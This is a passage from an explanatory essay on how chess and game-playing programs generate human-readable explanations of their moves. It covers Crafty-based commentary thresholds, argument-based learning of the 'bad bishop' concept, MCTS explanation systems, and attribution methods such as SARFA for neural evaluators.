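One of the two worked examples comes from a game that Garry Kasparov won against Alexei Shirov at Horgen in 1994. Kasparov, playing White, had just attacked an unprotected bishop on b7 with his rook. Shirov defended it by moving a knight to c5 (16...Nc5). Crafty scored this move +0.43, slightly better for White. It rated defending the bishop with a rook (16...Ra7) as the better move, at −0.01.

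In Crafty's line after 16...Ra7, both sides castle and Black exchanges the b7 bishop for White's strong knight on d5. The line ends at 21...Bg5. The table lists every entry in the tutor's vector of differences, the phrase it produced in the raw comment, and how the rules handled it.

| Feature | Points | Raw comment | Refined comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Changes in Black's favor** | **111** | | |
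| Closeness of pieces to the enemy king | 51 | "improve king tropism" | Left out |
| Pawns | 27 | "improve pawn structure" | Black has better pawns |
| White knights on secure squares | 15 | "eliminate opponent's knight outposts" | White has lost a strong knight |
| White knights near the center | 6 | "reduce opponent's knights centralization" | Merged with the row above |
| White's back rank | 12 | "weaken opponent's back rank" | Canceled |
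| **Changes in White's favor** | **72** | | |
| Black's bishop pair | 20 | "eliminate your bishop pair" | Black has lost the bishop pair |
| Black's back rank | 12 | "weaken your back rank" | Canceled |
| Black pawns on the bishop's color | 12 | "weaken your Bishop plus Pawns" | Left out |
| Mobility of White's bishop | 12 | "increase the Bishops' mobility" | White has a better bishop |
| Position of White's bishop | 10 | "improve the Bishop's position" | Merged with the row above |
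| Mobility of Black's bishops | 6 | "decrease your Bishops' mobility" | Left out |

The refined comment is much easier to read, and "White no longer has a strong Knight" is something a teacher might well say. But the comment reflects a much smaller gain for Black than the vector does. The vector gives Black a net gain of 39 points, while the entries behind the comment add up to 48 points for Black (27 + 15 + 6) and 42 for White (20 + 12 + 10), a net gain of only 6. The difference comes mainly from the largest entry, 51 points for king tropism, which the tutor leaves out because its rule combines this entry with king safety and mentions an initiative against the king only if the total is above 60. The rule as printed also ignores the sign of the total, so if the change had been 70 points in Black's favor, the tutor would have said that White had the initiative.

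The refined comment adds that Black has improved the activity of his pieces. This claim is based on two activity scores that aren't in the table, so a reader can't check it. The table's two rows on mobility both favor White.

Comparing only the first and last positions also separates changes that belong together. When the bishop captures on d5, Black loses the bishop pair and White loses the strong knight. A human commentator would say that Black gives up the bishop pair for the knight, but the tutor lists the two losses on opposite sides as if they were unrelated. The raw comment also states incorrectly that the move allows the opponent to eliminate Black's bishop pair, when Black chooses to give it up.

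Neither comment mentions that the rook move defends the bishop, which is the first thing a chess player would notice. The evaluator has no entry for a threat that the move has stopped. The bishop is on the board at the start of the line, and by the end Black has exchanged it for a knight, so comparing the two positions doesn't show that the bishop was in danger.

### Why the rook move and not the knight move?

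Because the table compares the beginning and end of one line, it shows what Black can expect to gain after 16...Ra7 but not why this is better than 16...Nc5. To explain the preference, the tutor would need a second vector for the line after the knight move. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels the starting position, which both lines share, and leaves the difference between their final positions. By Crafty's scores, this difference is 44 centipawns in favor of the rook move (from +0.43 to −0.01). The table's net figure of 39 is close to this only by chance.

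The second vector could change the list of reasons completely. Both sides castle in Crafty's line, as they did in the actual game after 16...Nc5, and this probably accounts for part of the large change in king tropism. If the king tropism entry is about as large after the knight move, it is no reason to prefer the rook move. A comparison should then leave it out, as the tutor did, although the tutor's rule excluded it for a different reason. Sadikov and colleagues planned to compare a player's move with the best one in this way, but described the idea as still highly experimental.

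The table for the rook move can't contain Kasparov's reply or its consequences. He gave up his rook for the bishop on b7. Keene (1994), in *Double bill*, his chess column in *The Spectator*, called this "an amazing sacrifice to cement his control of the light squares". Black's knight had to recapture, and after White's next move, pawn to b4, it had no safe square to move to. Black had also lost the bishop that could have challenged the white knight on d5. If Black had played 16...Ra7, Kasparov could have made the same capture, but Black would have retaken with the rook, and the knight would not have been stuck on b7.

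The tutor's remark about White's strong knight comes close to a good explanation, but it leaves out the contrast between the two moves. Playing 16...Ra7 makes it easier for Black to exchange this knight, while 16...Nc5 lets White remove the piece that would have made the exchange. Sadikov and colleagues don't print Crafty's line after 16...Nc5, so it is unclear whether the engine's analysis had the sacrifice as White's best reply. An explanation would have been useful to Shirov, who, according to ChessBase's *Modern Classics*, could not understand where he had gone wrong because all his moves had seemed logical.

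In their other example, from a 1991 game between Nigel Short and Jan Timman, Short declined to win a pawn. The grandmaster John Nunn agreed, because Black would have had good development and active bishops in return. The tutor recommends winning the pawn and comments that Black gets the bishop pair and better bishops. It names nearly the same considerations as Nunn but reaches the opposite decision. As with QBKG's graded words, the reader can't tell from the comment why the pawn should outweigh the bishops. These two positions are the only evidence Sadikov and colleagues offer. They did not test the tutor with players or ask independent experts to grade its comments.

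### Choosing where to look along the line

Bad moves are harder to explain than good ones. After a mistake, the search assumes the best play by both sides, and the damage may have changed form by the end of the line. Sadikov and colleagues give an example in which White carelessly moves a pawn and Black's knight gets a strong square that no pawn can attack. Later in the line, Black exchanges this knight for a bishop, which breaks up White's bishop pair and doubles White's pawns. The tutor would list the lost bishop pair and the weak pawns as the faults of the pawn move. This is correct, but a student who has just moved the pawn needs to know that the move gave Black's knight a strong square.

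Stopping the comparison earlier would fix this case but make others worse, because a sacrifice may look like a plain loss until its effects appear. The right length also depends on the reader. A strong player can connect a pawn move with doubled pawns six moves later, while a beginner may not see past the first reply. A beginner may also not play the rest of the line, and then the final position never arises. Sadikov and colleagues left the choice of length to future work. The tutor could avoid a single cutoff by comparing the starting position with every quiet position along the line. It could then mention an advantage that appears and is later exchanged for another, and say when each happens.

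### The replies that nobody plays

Even a principal variation of the ideal length leaves out part of the reason for a move. It contains one reply to each move, but the opponent often chooses that reply only because the others are worse. In the following invented position, White can move the queen to h5, threatening checkmate by capturing the pawn on h7, or make a quiet rook move.

| White's move | Black's reply | What follows | Score for White |
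|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to h5 | Pawn to g6 | The queen retreats | +0.5 |
| Queen to h5 | Bishop to d7 | The queen captures on h7, checkmate | +200 |
| Rook to e1 | Pawn to g6 | White develops a knight | +0.4 |
| Rook to e1 | Bishop to d7 | White develops a knight | +0.2 |

Black answers the queen move with the pawn, so the queen move is worth +0.5 and the rook move +0.2. Comparing the start and end of the best line would show that the pawns in front of Black's king have become weaker, and the tutor would comment that the queen move aims to weaken Black's king position. A learner might ask why Black would allow that. Black does so to avoid checkmate on h7, but that checkmate is in the second row, which is not part of the principal variation.

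White's choice of move also depends on this row. If the mate didn't work and the line scored 0.0 instead of +200, Black would develop the bishop. The queen move would then be worth 0.0, and White would choose the rook move, even though the score in the first row would be the same. The comment describes only that first row, so what it says about the weakened king is correct, but it omits the mate, which White's choice also depends on.

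The program can't mention every failed reply, because most positions have dozens. It should mention those the reader is likely to try, such as an ordinary developing move that loses at once. An engine could find candidates by looking for replies that its evaluator scores well at first but its search later refutes. The program could also write a plan covering what the player should do against several replies.

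### Summarizing thousands of simulated games

In Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero, the program runs many simulations from the current position. In each one, it mostly follows moves that have done well so far, but sometimes chooses moves it has rarely tried. The simulation ends with an estimate of the result, from random play or an evaluator, and the program includes this estimate in the average for every move along the way. A move's value therefore depends on many different continuations, and any one line accounts for only a small part of it.

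Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, explain such a search in two steps. They first choose a few moves and positions from the tree that are relevant to the question, then summarize everything the search found below them. They built a system for Connect Four and for Breakthrough, a game in which each side tries to get a piece to the far end of the board. When asked to explain its decision, the program shows the most likely next moves and some alternatives at each turn, so the user can also see replies that aren't played. It can also match its wording to how certain the averages are, calling one alternative "definitely worse" and another "probably worse".

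The summaries count how often something happens in the simulations. Suppose a search has run 800 simulations that begin with the recommended move, and the opponent captures a certain piece in 80 of them. Another 200 begin with the move that the user suggests, and the opponent captures the piece in 90. The program can then report that the piece is much safer after the recommended move, with a 10% chance of capture instead of 45%. The tutor by Sadikov and colleagues would find this difference only if the capture was in the principal variation.

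These percentages describe the games that the search simulated, which include early tries of poor moves, and not what a good opponent would do. The comment also explains the choice less directly than a term in Crafty's sum does, because the search picks its move by results and visit counts, not by how often a particular piece survives. Losing the piece may make the alternative bad, or it may just tend to happen in games that are already lost. The designers also have to decide which events to count for each kind of game. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) argues for explanations that don't depend on such knowledge of the game.

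### Searching again to answer a question

Sometimes the search tree doesn't contain the answer. In *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers imagine a chess student who asks why the program suggests such a timid move when the student could capture the enemy queen. The search, guided by chess knowledge, may have spent no time on the capture because it leads to an obviously bad exchange. To answer, the program has to run a new search that concentrates on the capture and compare the result with its original choice.

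Baier and Kaisers's system for Connect Four and Breakthrough lets a user explore the moves that follow in several ways. The user can have the program search a particular move for longer, then see whether its recommendation changes and how that move compares with the one it first recommended. The user can also have it assume a certain reply, such as an immediate recapture, and search again. In the example with the queen on h5, a learner could have the program assume that Black develops the bishop, and the new search would find the checkmate. Baier and Kaisers had not yet tested these features with users.

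An answer from a new search does not quite explain the original decision. If the program ignored the queen capture because a neural network rated it as unpromising, that low rating is the actual reason, and the bad exchange is something the program found only after the student asked. The second answer is far more useful to a student. The new search may also show that the capture is strong, in which case an honest explanation has to include the program's mistake. Baier and Kaisers add that the original search may still have been sensible, given how little time it had. They would like future programs to combine both kinds of reason, for instance by pointing out a move that the network rated highly but the search found to be disastrous.

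The newest systems use a language model to handle the conversation. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, save the search tree and use Llama 3.3 to identify the move and position a question is about. A separate step checks whether the tree holds enough evidence. If it doesn't, the program runs more simulations from that position. The language model then writes an answer from the statistics. Earlier systems translated questions into formal logic, which experts had to adapt for every new task.

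Lu and colleagues tried this on FrozenLake, a game in which a player must cross a small grid of slippery ice without falling into a hole. They wrote 21 questions, and the model identified the position correctly in 20 but the move in only 15. The check for missing evidence, which follows fixed rules and involves a person, was right every time. In 15 cases, the final answer mentioned all the evidence Lu and colleagues were looking for.

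Their sample answer shows that a count of mentions guarantees little. The program had moved left because that move had the best average value, −0.733, against −0.761 for moving right and −0.789 for moving down. The language model reported these values correctly and added that the program had rejected moving down because of its high risk, 34.1%. But it gave the risk of moving left as 58.4%, so by these figures the rejected move was safer. It later gave the risk of moving down as 78.4%. The answer also left out at least one available move without giving a reason. Lu and colleagues noticed the omission but didn't comment on the contradictory figures. An automatic check of every number in the answer against the saved tree could have caught them.

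## How is it decided which differences are large enough to mention?

Checking an answer's figures against the saved search tree removes false numbers, but it doesn't determine which of the true ones are worth mentioning. Crafty's evaluator alone has about 100 positional features, and any two moves will differ slightly in many of them.

A program that comments on moves has to decide whether to mention a difference, which word of degree to use, and when to describe several features together as one concept. If White's pawn structure improves by 15 centipawns, for example, the program can say nothing, or write "slightly better pawns" or simply "better pawns". If three features of one black bishop each get worse by 8 centipawns, it can omit all three as trivial or combine them into a remark that players would recognize, such as "Black has a bad bishop". The programmer can set the cut-offs for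 these decisions, an expert can write them into rules, or a learning program can fit them to experts' judgments.

### Cut-offs that programmers choose

The thresholds most players know are those for labels such as "mistake" and "blunder". Chess.com's help page *How are moves classified* gives them in expected points, which run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A Lichess forum discussion, *What Constitutes an Inaccuracy?*, quotes that site's cut-offs from its source code. Lichess uses its own scale of winning chances, so its cut-offs aren't directly comparable with Chess.com's. GNU Backgammon, a free backgammon program, measures how many points a move loses on average. Michel (2019), one of its developers, gave its default thresholds in *Errors tagging in analysis*.

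| Program | Mildest label | Middle label | Severest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess.com | Inaccuracy, 0.05 | Mistake, 0.10 | Blunder, 0.20 |
| Lichess | Inaccuracy, 0.1 | Mistake, 0.2 | Blunder, 0.3 |
| GNU Backgammon | Doubtful, 0.04 | Bad, 0.08 | Very bad, 0.16 |

Nothing in either game determines these figures. Michel proposed lowering the backgammon values to 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12 because players in online forums seemed to have become stricter. Under his proposal, a move that loses 0.07 points would change from "doubtful" to "bad", although neither the game nor the evaluator had changed. GNU Backgammon also lets users set their own limits.

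Whether a loss counts as large depends on the unit used to measure it. Engineers at Duolingo, which teaches chess as well as languages, explain why they don't define a blunder by the centipawns lost. A player who misses a checkmate but is still a queen ahead may drop from 10,000 centipawns, a conventional value for mate, to 1,000, and will probably still win. Under the Lichess formula for winning chances, a loss of 300 centipawns from an even position lowers the chance of winning from 50% to about 25%, while the same loss from +1,000 lowers it from about 98% to 93%.

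Duolingo and Chess.com also adjust the conversion to the player's level. Duolingo's engineers point out that a grandmaster who is a bishop ahead will win practically every time, while for a beginner the game is still close to even. The same move can therefore be a blunder for one player and a small slip for another. This makes sense in teaching, but the label then describes the likely result of a game between people, not just the engine's evaluation of the position.

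A program needs a different kind of threshold for praise, because the best move loses nothing and in most positions isn't remarkable. According to GNU Backgammon's *Checker play statistics*, the program can't mark good moves automatically. Chess.com calls a move brilliant if it is a good piece sacrifice and meets some further conditions. Duolingo uses neural networks trained to predict human moves. One of its tests for brilliance is whether the player finds a good move when the networks give all the good moves together a low probability. One of Duolingo's examples, AlphaZero's queen retreat into the corner, wouldn't meet Chess.com's definition because it sacrificed nothing.

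### Numbers that experts write into rules

Labels like these grade a move by a single number and don't explain why. A comment that gives reasons needs a cut-off for each feature or group of features, and setting these cut-offs takes knowledge of the game. Two titled players supplied the numbers for the tutor by Sadikov and colleagues, including the 65 points for an active bishop pair. Guid (2010), one of the two, describes a later version in his thesis *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*. Its rule for "Black has improved the pawn structure" has three cut-offs. Black must have enough pawns left for the remark to make sense, and both the overall pawn score and the sum of five features (for weak, doubled, passed, isolated and adjacent pawns) must have moved far enough in Black's favor.

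The experts chose these numbers after studying what Crafty's values mean. Anyone can read such a rule and change it. Guid recommends making it stricter when in doubt, because he considers a false comment worse than none. For example, if the program sometimes praises a pawn structure that hasn't improved, raising the last cut-off will make it comment less often but more reliably.

Fixed cut-offs can also make comments unstable. In the Kasparov–Shirov example, the tutor's comment on 16...Ra7 included the remark that White had improved the bishop. The rule of Sadikov and colleagues required the bishop's mobility to rise by at least 12 points, and it rose by exactly 12. Guid's thesis analyzes the same move with a different continuation from Crafty, in which the gain is only 3, and the remark about the bishop is missing. The entry for pawn structure fell from 27 to 15 points, which was still enough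 for a comment, but a cut-off of 20 would have removed that remark too. A reader would get different reasons for the same move because the engine expected different play several moves later.

Writing the numbers by hand is much harder when the concept is subtle. Chess players call a bishop bad when its own pawns stand on squares of its color, where they block its path and it cannot guard the squares in front of them. Central pawns do the most harm. Crafty has related features, but its penalty for pawns on the bishop's color is the same wherever the pawns stand. Guid gives a position with a typical bad bishop, then moves two of the central pawns to the edge of the board and a rook to another square. The bishop is now clearly not bad, but Crafty's features give it a slightly lower score because it attacks one fewer square.

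In *Learning Positional Features for Annotating Chess Games* (2008), Guid, Možina and colleagues first asked the two experts, both strong players, to define a bad bishop using only Crafty's features. The experts wrote three rules, each of which called a bishop bad if its penalty for pawns on its own color was above a certain threshold and its mobility was below another. When the same experts then judged the bishops in 200 positions, the rules matched their judgments in only 59%. They judged 120 of the bishops not bad, so a program that always answered "not bad" would have scored 60%. The experts could recognize a bad bishop far more reliably than they could define one, even allowing for the difficulty of the sample, in which the researchers had deliberately included many bishops that the rules classified as bad.

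### Learning what a bad bishop is

Argument-based machine learning is designed for this situation. The expert explains individual cases, and the program turns the explanations into general rules with numerical cut-offs. *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning* (Možina, Guid and colleagues, 2008) tests the method on the bad bishop. Two experts, woman grandmaster Jana Krivec and FIDE master Matej Guid, judged the bishop bad in 78 of 200 middlegame positions where Black had one bishop. The researchers used 100 positions for learning and 100 for testing, with the same proportion of bad bishops in each half.

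The process runs in a loop:

1. The program learns a set of rules from the labeled positions.
2. It finds the critical example, the position whose label its rules predict worst, and asks the experts why the bishop there is bad or not bad.
3. The researchers translate the answer into features, which they call attributes, and program a new attribute if no existing one fits. They attach the argument to that position only.
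4. The program learns again, and at least one of its rules for this position must now contain the argument.
5. It looks for a counterexample, a position with the opposite label that the new argument makes harder to classify. It asks the experts what distinguishes the two positions, and they refine the argument until no counterexample remains. Then the loop starts again.

In the first critical example, the experts had judged the bishop not bad because the pawns didn't seriously restrict it. Crafty's mobility feature didn't capture this, because it also counts pieces that may soon move as obstacles. The researchers therefore added the attribute "improved bishop mobility", the number of squares the bishop could reach if only pawns blocked it. The argument became "improved bishop mobility is high".

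The program responded with a counterexample in which this mobility was high but the experts had called the bishop bad. They explained that this position had more pawns on the bishop's color, some of them in the center. This led to another attribute, "bad pawns", which adds up the pawns on the bishop's color with a weight for each square. With both conditions in the argument, the program found no more counterexamples and produced this rule:

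if IMPROVED BISHOP MOBILITY≥4 and BAD PAWNS≤32 then BISHOP=NOT BAD

The rule applied to 39 of the 100 learning positions, and the experts had judged the bishop not bad in all 39. They had said only "high" and "low", and the program found the numbers 4 and 32. The experts still influenced the second number, because they had helped to set the weights for the squares. In the companion study, a pawn on d5 counts 24, one on e6 counts 16 and one on a6 counts 2. Pawns on d5 and e6 therefore add up to 40, which is above the cut-off of 32, while pawns on e6 and a6 add up to 18, well below it.

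The cut-offs also vary from rule to rule. Another rule for "not bad" requires a mobility of only 2, but it allows no more than 26 points of bad pawns, with hardly any of them blocked by enemy pawns or pieces. A rule for "bad" combines a mobility of 3 or less with at least 20 points of the bishop's own pawns on its diagonals. How much mobility counts as low therefore depends on the pawns, which may be why the experts couldn't settle on one number in advance.

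One of the experts' answers couldn't be turned into an attribute. They had called a bishop bad because its own pawns blocked both of its diagonals, and the program asked why a similar bishop in another position was not bad. They replied that this bishop and the queen could together create serious threats against the enemy king. The answer was relevant, but expressing it would have required several very sophisticated attributes for attacking chances, so the program went on to another counterexample that the experts could explain by mobility. The final rules therefore describe a bad bishop by pawns and available squares, and an annotator that uses them may call a dangerous attacking bishop bad.

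### How much the arguments contributed

The first rules, learned from Crafty's features alone, classified 72% of the test positions correctly. After eight rounds, with seven arguments and five new attributes, the figure was 95%, although with 100 test positions the true rate could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%. The two experts who supplied the labels and arguments also co-wrote the study, so the 95% measures agreement with their shared view of bad bishops, which other players might not hold.

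New attributes help any learning method, so Možina and colleagues also gave them to three methods that didn't use the arguments. All three improved, but the method with arguments still did better. The companion study, which ran for 14 rounds and added six attributes, gives exact figures. Precision is the share of the bishops a method called bad that the experts also judged bad.

| Method | Accuracy, Crafty's features | Precision, Crafty's features | Accuracy, new attributes added | Precision, new attributes added |
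|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 71% | 64% | 85% | 85% |
| Logistic regression | 80% | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Rules without arguments | 73% | 75% | 91% | 94% |
| Rules with arguments | | | 94% | 96% |

For the rule learner, the new attributes raised accuracy by 18 percentage points, and the arguments raised it by another 3. Three points is six positions out of 200, so the second gain could easily be chance. But the experts thought of the new attributes only because the program kept giving them particular positions to explain. The arguments may therefore have helped mainly by revealing to the researchers which attributes were missing.

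The companion study's figures are also somewhat inflated. The tests used the same 200 positions from which the program had chosen its questions. When asked a question, the experts could also decide that they had misjudged the bishop, in which case the researchers changed the label. Some of these changes probably corrected real mistakes, but each also brought the labels closer to the rules.

### When silence is better than a mistake

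Accuracy gives equal weight to false comments and missed ones. Guid disagrees with this weighting, so the companion study also reported precision and learned rules only for "bad". If no rule applies, the program doesn't comment on the bishop. The final seven rules, learned from all 200 positions, didn't wrongly classify any of them as bad. Each rule can also give a reason for its verdict. One leads to the comment that the bishop is bad because pawns on its color stand ahead of it and the pawns of both sides restrict its mobility.

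Recall is the share of all truly bad bishops that the program finds. Raising the cut-off usually increases precision and lowers recall. In an invented example of choosing a cut-off, experts find a bad bishop in 40 of 100 positions, and the program comments whenever the score exceeds the cut-off.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Comments made | 30 | 50 |
| Correct comments | 27 | 36 |
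| False comments | 3 | 14 |
| Omissions | 13 | 4 |
| Precision | 27/30 = 90% | 36/50 = 72% |
| Recall | 27/40 = 67.5% | 36/40 = 90% |

Let an omission cost 1 and a false comment cost c. The high threshold then costs 3c + 13 and the low one 14c + 4. The high threshold is cheaper when

3c + 13 < 14c + 4, that is, when c > 9/11

So the high threshold is better whenever a false statement is more than about 0.82 times as bad as an omission. If a false comment is three times as bad as a missing one, as Guid's view might suggest, the total penalty is 22 for the high threshold and 46 for the low one. Warnings that a piece is in danger are different, because a beginner who gets no warning may lose the piece, while an unnecessary warning takes only a moment's thought. If a false warning is half as bad as a missing one, the penalty is 14.5 for the high threshold and 11 for the low one. One program may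 therefore need a high threshold for remarks on strategy and a low one for warnings.

Precision also depends on how common the feature is. Suppose the experts would answer "yes" for only 10% of the positions in ordinary games. At the high threshold, the program still detects 67.5% of these and wrongly comments on 5% of the rest. In 2,000 positions it makes 135 correct comments and 90 false ones, so its precision drops from 90% to 60% because many more of the positions lack the feature. The bad-bishop studies are open to this problem, since about 40% of their positions contained bad bishops and the companion study had selected for them.

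### Ranking goals instead of setting cut-offs

In some endgames, a program can choose what to mention without weighing one difference against another. Tablebases are databases of the results of perfect play for every position with few pieces. Their moves are correct but often make no sense to people. Guid recounts that John Roycroft, a specialist in chess studies, spent a year trying to learn from a tablebase how to win with two bishops against a knight, and still failed to win many of the winning positions.

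Guid and his colleagues used a similar exchange between an expert and a learning program to obtain instructions for checkmate with a bishop and knight. The instructions list ten goals in order of importance, plus a default for positions where none applies. Checkmate is first, building a barrier around the enemy king is fourth, and bringing the knight closer is tenth. The player should pursue the highest achievable goal. If a move builds the barrier and brings the knight closer, the barrier is the reason to give, and nobody has to decide how many centipawns either is worth. At the start, the expert couldn't have written such precise instructions and didn't know some of the concepts in them.

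The method works because the stronger side in this endgame has a single purpose, and every goal on the list is a step toward it. In the middlegame, a player may have to choose between an extra pawn and a pair of active bishops, and neither is always more important. A ranking of middlegame goals would also need cut-offs, because a huge gain in a lower goal can outweigh a tiny gain in a higher one.

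### What annotated games leave out

Asking experts about 200 positions takes a lot of their time, but databases already contain millions of judgments by strong players. Chess annotators mark moves with standard symbols, from "??" for a very poor move to "!!" for a very good one, and use another set to rate positions from equal to decisively better for one side. Wirth and Fürnkranz's *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations* reports 86,767 annotated games in one commercial database, with 1.67 million annotated moves.

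The symbols rank moves without measuring the differences between them, so Wirth and Fürnkranz converted them into preferences. If an annotator marks one move "!" and another in the same position "?", the evaluator should score the position after the first move higher. If the evaluator is a weighted sum, the weighted differences between the two positions' features must add up to more than zero. The learning program looks for weights that satisfy as many of these conditions as possible. Wirth and Fürnkranz put the learned weights into the chess engine Cuckoo and had the different versions play one another.

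The engine with learned weights played much better than one with random weights but much worse than the original, whose weights a programmer had tuned by hand. In a later study, *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases* (2014), Wirth and Fürnkranz also compared whole positions within each game, which gave them about 5 million preferences. The engine still played worse than the original and underestimated the value of the pieces. They suspected that this was because annotators comment only on interesting positions and skip obvious ones, such as those where a player is a queen down.

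In one experiment, researchers took positions that an annotator had called decisive, removed another piece from the losing side, and labeled the new position as even worse for that side. Engines trained with these artificial examples did better in every comparison, although they still didn't match the original.

An annotator's silence can't count as a "no" when setting explanation thresholds. If a grandmaster doesn't mention a bad bishop, it may not be bad, it may be too obviously bad to need mentioning, or something else in the position may matter more. A program that treated every uncommented bishop as not bad would learn its threshold as if all three cases were the same. The bad-bishop studies avoided this by getting an explicit answer for every position. Annotated games are better evidence for deciding when to comment, because they show which moments strong players think are worth a remark.

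### Experts who draw the line in different places

Annotators seem to agree more on which of two moves is better than on how much better it is. Wirth and Fürnkranz found direct contradictions in fewer than 0.2% of the preferences in their first study. This is limited evidence of agreement, because two annotators can contradict each other only if they judge the same moves in the same position, and most positions after the opening occur in just one game. Wirth and Fürnkranz warned that one annotator may call an advantage decisive where another would call it moderate, so their later study compared position symbols only within a single game.

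Words of degree are more vulnerable to this problem than the choice of what to mention. Suppose one expert starts saying "much better" at 60 centipawns and another at 120. A program fitted to both will probably learn a cut-off somewhere between the two, which neither expert uses. Krivec and Guid faced a similar difficulty when they judged bishops. Under their written criteria, they had to decide whether improving or exchanging the bishop would "notably" change the evaluation and whether the pawns "notably" limited the bishop, so the learned numbers depend on what these two players understood by "notably".

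A program can instead learn each expert's standard separately. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for the quality of chess puzzles. Eight strong players, five of them with official titles, rated the same 12 puzzles, and a language model learned to imitate each player's ratings. For each player, a program chose examples for the model's instructions from six of the puzzles and used the other six to check which selection worked best. This approach models strict and lenient judges separately, but with only six puzzles for checking, a single rating changes the measured agreement by 17 percentage points. A teacher who wanted a program to apply their own standards in its comments would have to label many more examples.

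### Agreement with experts is not faithfulness

Even if all experts agreed and a program matched them perfectly, its comments could still misrepresent how the engine evaluated a move. Crafty has no definition of a bad bishop. The learned rules take central pawns into account, while Crafty's penalty is the same for a pawn on d5 as for one on h7. If Crafty rejects a move and the program explains that the move leaves Black with a bad bishop, every expert might accept the comment, but Crafty didn't reject the move for that reason.

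A program can reduce this gap by applying two thresholds. It uses the expert threshold to decide whether "Black's bishop is bad" is a fair description, and a second threshold, on Crafty's terms for the bishop, to decide whether the word "because" is justified. Suppose one move scores 60 centipawns better than another and the bishop's terms account for 8 of them. The program could mention that the bishop is bad but shouldn't give that as the reason for the move. If the bishop's terms account for 45 of the 60, calling it the reason is much more defensible. It would still be a paraphrase, since Crafty counted pawns and squares and the listener will think of a blocked center. QBKG didn't need a second threshold because its thresholds came from the evaluator's coefficients, but they couldn't guarantee that an expert would find the comment sensible.

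The two standards conflict most clearly when the program's evaluation depends on something a commentator wouldn't mention. In the Kasparov–Shirov example, the tutor left out the largest entry, king tropism. Guid explains that commentators don't normally write that White's pieces are now less close to the king. Saying that Black's king had become safer would have been more natural, but it was unclear whether the king had been in danger. Leaving the entry out was sensible for a student. But Sadikov and colleagues also hoped that their comments would show engine programmers how their programs "think", and a programmer would want to know that this feature changed the score more than any other. A threshold that more closely matches what experts would say also hides more of the cases in which the engine's evaluation depends on different factors from theirs.

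## Can a neural network's evaluation be divided into separate reasons?

If a comment leaves out king tropism, the reader won't see it, but a programmer can still find it in Crafty's list of terms. A neural evaluator returns a score without such a list, so anyone who wants reasons must first find a way to divide that score into parts.

### What Stockfish gained and gave up

Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions using chess concepts that experts had written by hand and its developers had tuned in test games. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers added a neural evaluator on August 6, 2020. This type of network, called NNUE, came from computer shogi, and its inputs are little more than which piece stands on which square. In a test of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a lead of about 93 Elo rating points. In a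 second test, with more time and computing power, the lead was about 89 points. According to Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, the first release with the network was about 130 points stronger than its predecessor.

The developers kept the hand-written evaluation for three more years, partly because they thought it might supply useful inputs for the network or the search, but it never did. They deleted it in July 2023. Their note, reproduced in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, called it "probably the best of its class" but no longer important for the engine's strength. It made up about a quarter of the code. Version 16.1, released in February 2024, gained up to 27 points over version 16, but it also had a new network architecture and a second network, so the removal doesn't account for the gain. A forum copy of the Stockfish wiki, *sf wiki exploration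 nnue training outer flow*, puts the old evaluation about 250 points behind the neural one.

In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a TalkChess forum discussion, one participant argued that the old evaluation was still better for people because "its elements are mappable to those found in traditional strategy books". The network's arithmetic doesn't let a programmer print out such elements one by one. A typical unit in the network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is above zero, or 0 otherwise. Suppose that in one unit a knight adds 2, a bishop adds 3 and a fixed offset subtracts 4. The unit passes on 1 with both pieces on the board and 0 with only one of them. The 1 depends on both pieces together, so a program can't report a separate term for the knight the way QBKG could with its weighted features.

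### Removing one piece at a time

A simple way to find out what a piece contributes is to remove it and re-evaluate the position. Chess players have long done this in their heads. Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*, changed the "eval" command in the chess engine Stockfish to show an estimated value for each piece, found by removing the piece, evaluating the position, and putting the piece back. Another contributor, sscg13 (2026), removed these estimates almost five years later in *Dev Builds » 20260419-0510*.

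Such values describe the position but not the choice of move. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which White traps Black's queen and rook by moving a bishop to b6. The move works because a white knight on a4 protects the bishop. White's queen on d1 has no part in the trap, but removing it changes the score substantially because every white move becomes worse by about the same amount.

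Their method, SARFA, looks for pieces that affect the chosen move in particular. Let Q(s, a) be the engine's value for move a in position s, let a* be the chosen move, and let s′ be the position without the piece. SARFA converts the values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a*) = exp Q(s, a*) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The piece's specificity is the drop in the chosen move's share when the piece disappears:

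Δp = P(s, a*) − P(s′, a*)

For relevance, SARFA sets the chosen move aside and calculates the shares of the other moves among themselves, with and without the piece. It compares the two sets of shares using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is 0 when they are identical and grows as they move apart. The relevance K and the final score S are

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low if either is low. The following table applies the formulas to invented values, in pawns, for three moves in a position like this one.

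| Position | Bishop to b6 (chosen) | Quiet move | Bishop to b4 | Δp | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pieces present | +2 | +1 | −3 | | | |
| Without White's queen | −7 | −8 | −12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Without White's knight | 0 | +1 | −3 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Without Black's pawn on c6 | +2 | +1 | +4 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

Scoring each piece only by how much its removal changes the chosen move's value would give the queen 9, the knight 2 and the pawn 0. SARFA correctly gives the queen 0. Removing the pawn doesn't change the chosen move's value but makes a different bishop move attractive. Specificity alone would rank the pawn above the knight. Relevance reverses that order, although the pawn still gets half the knight's score.

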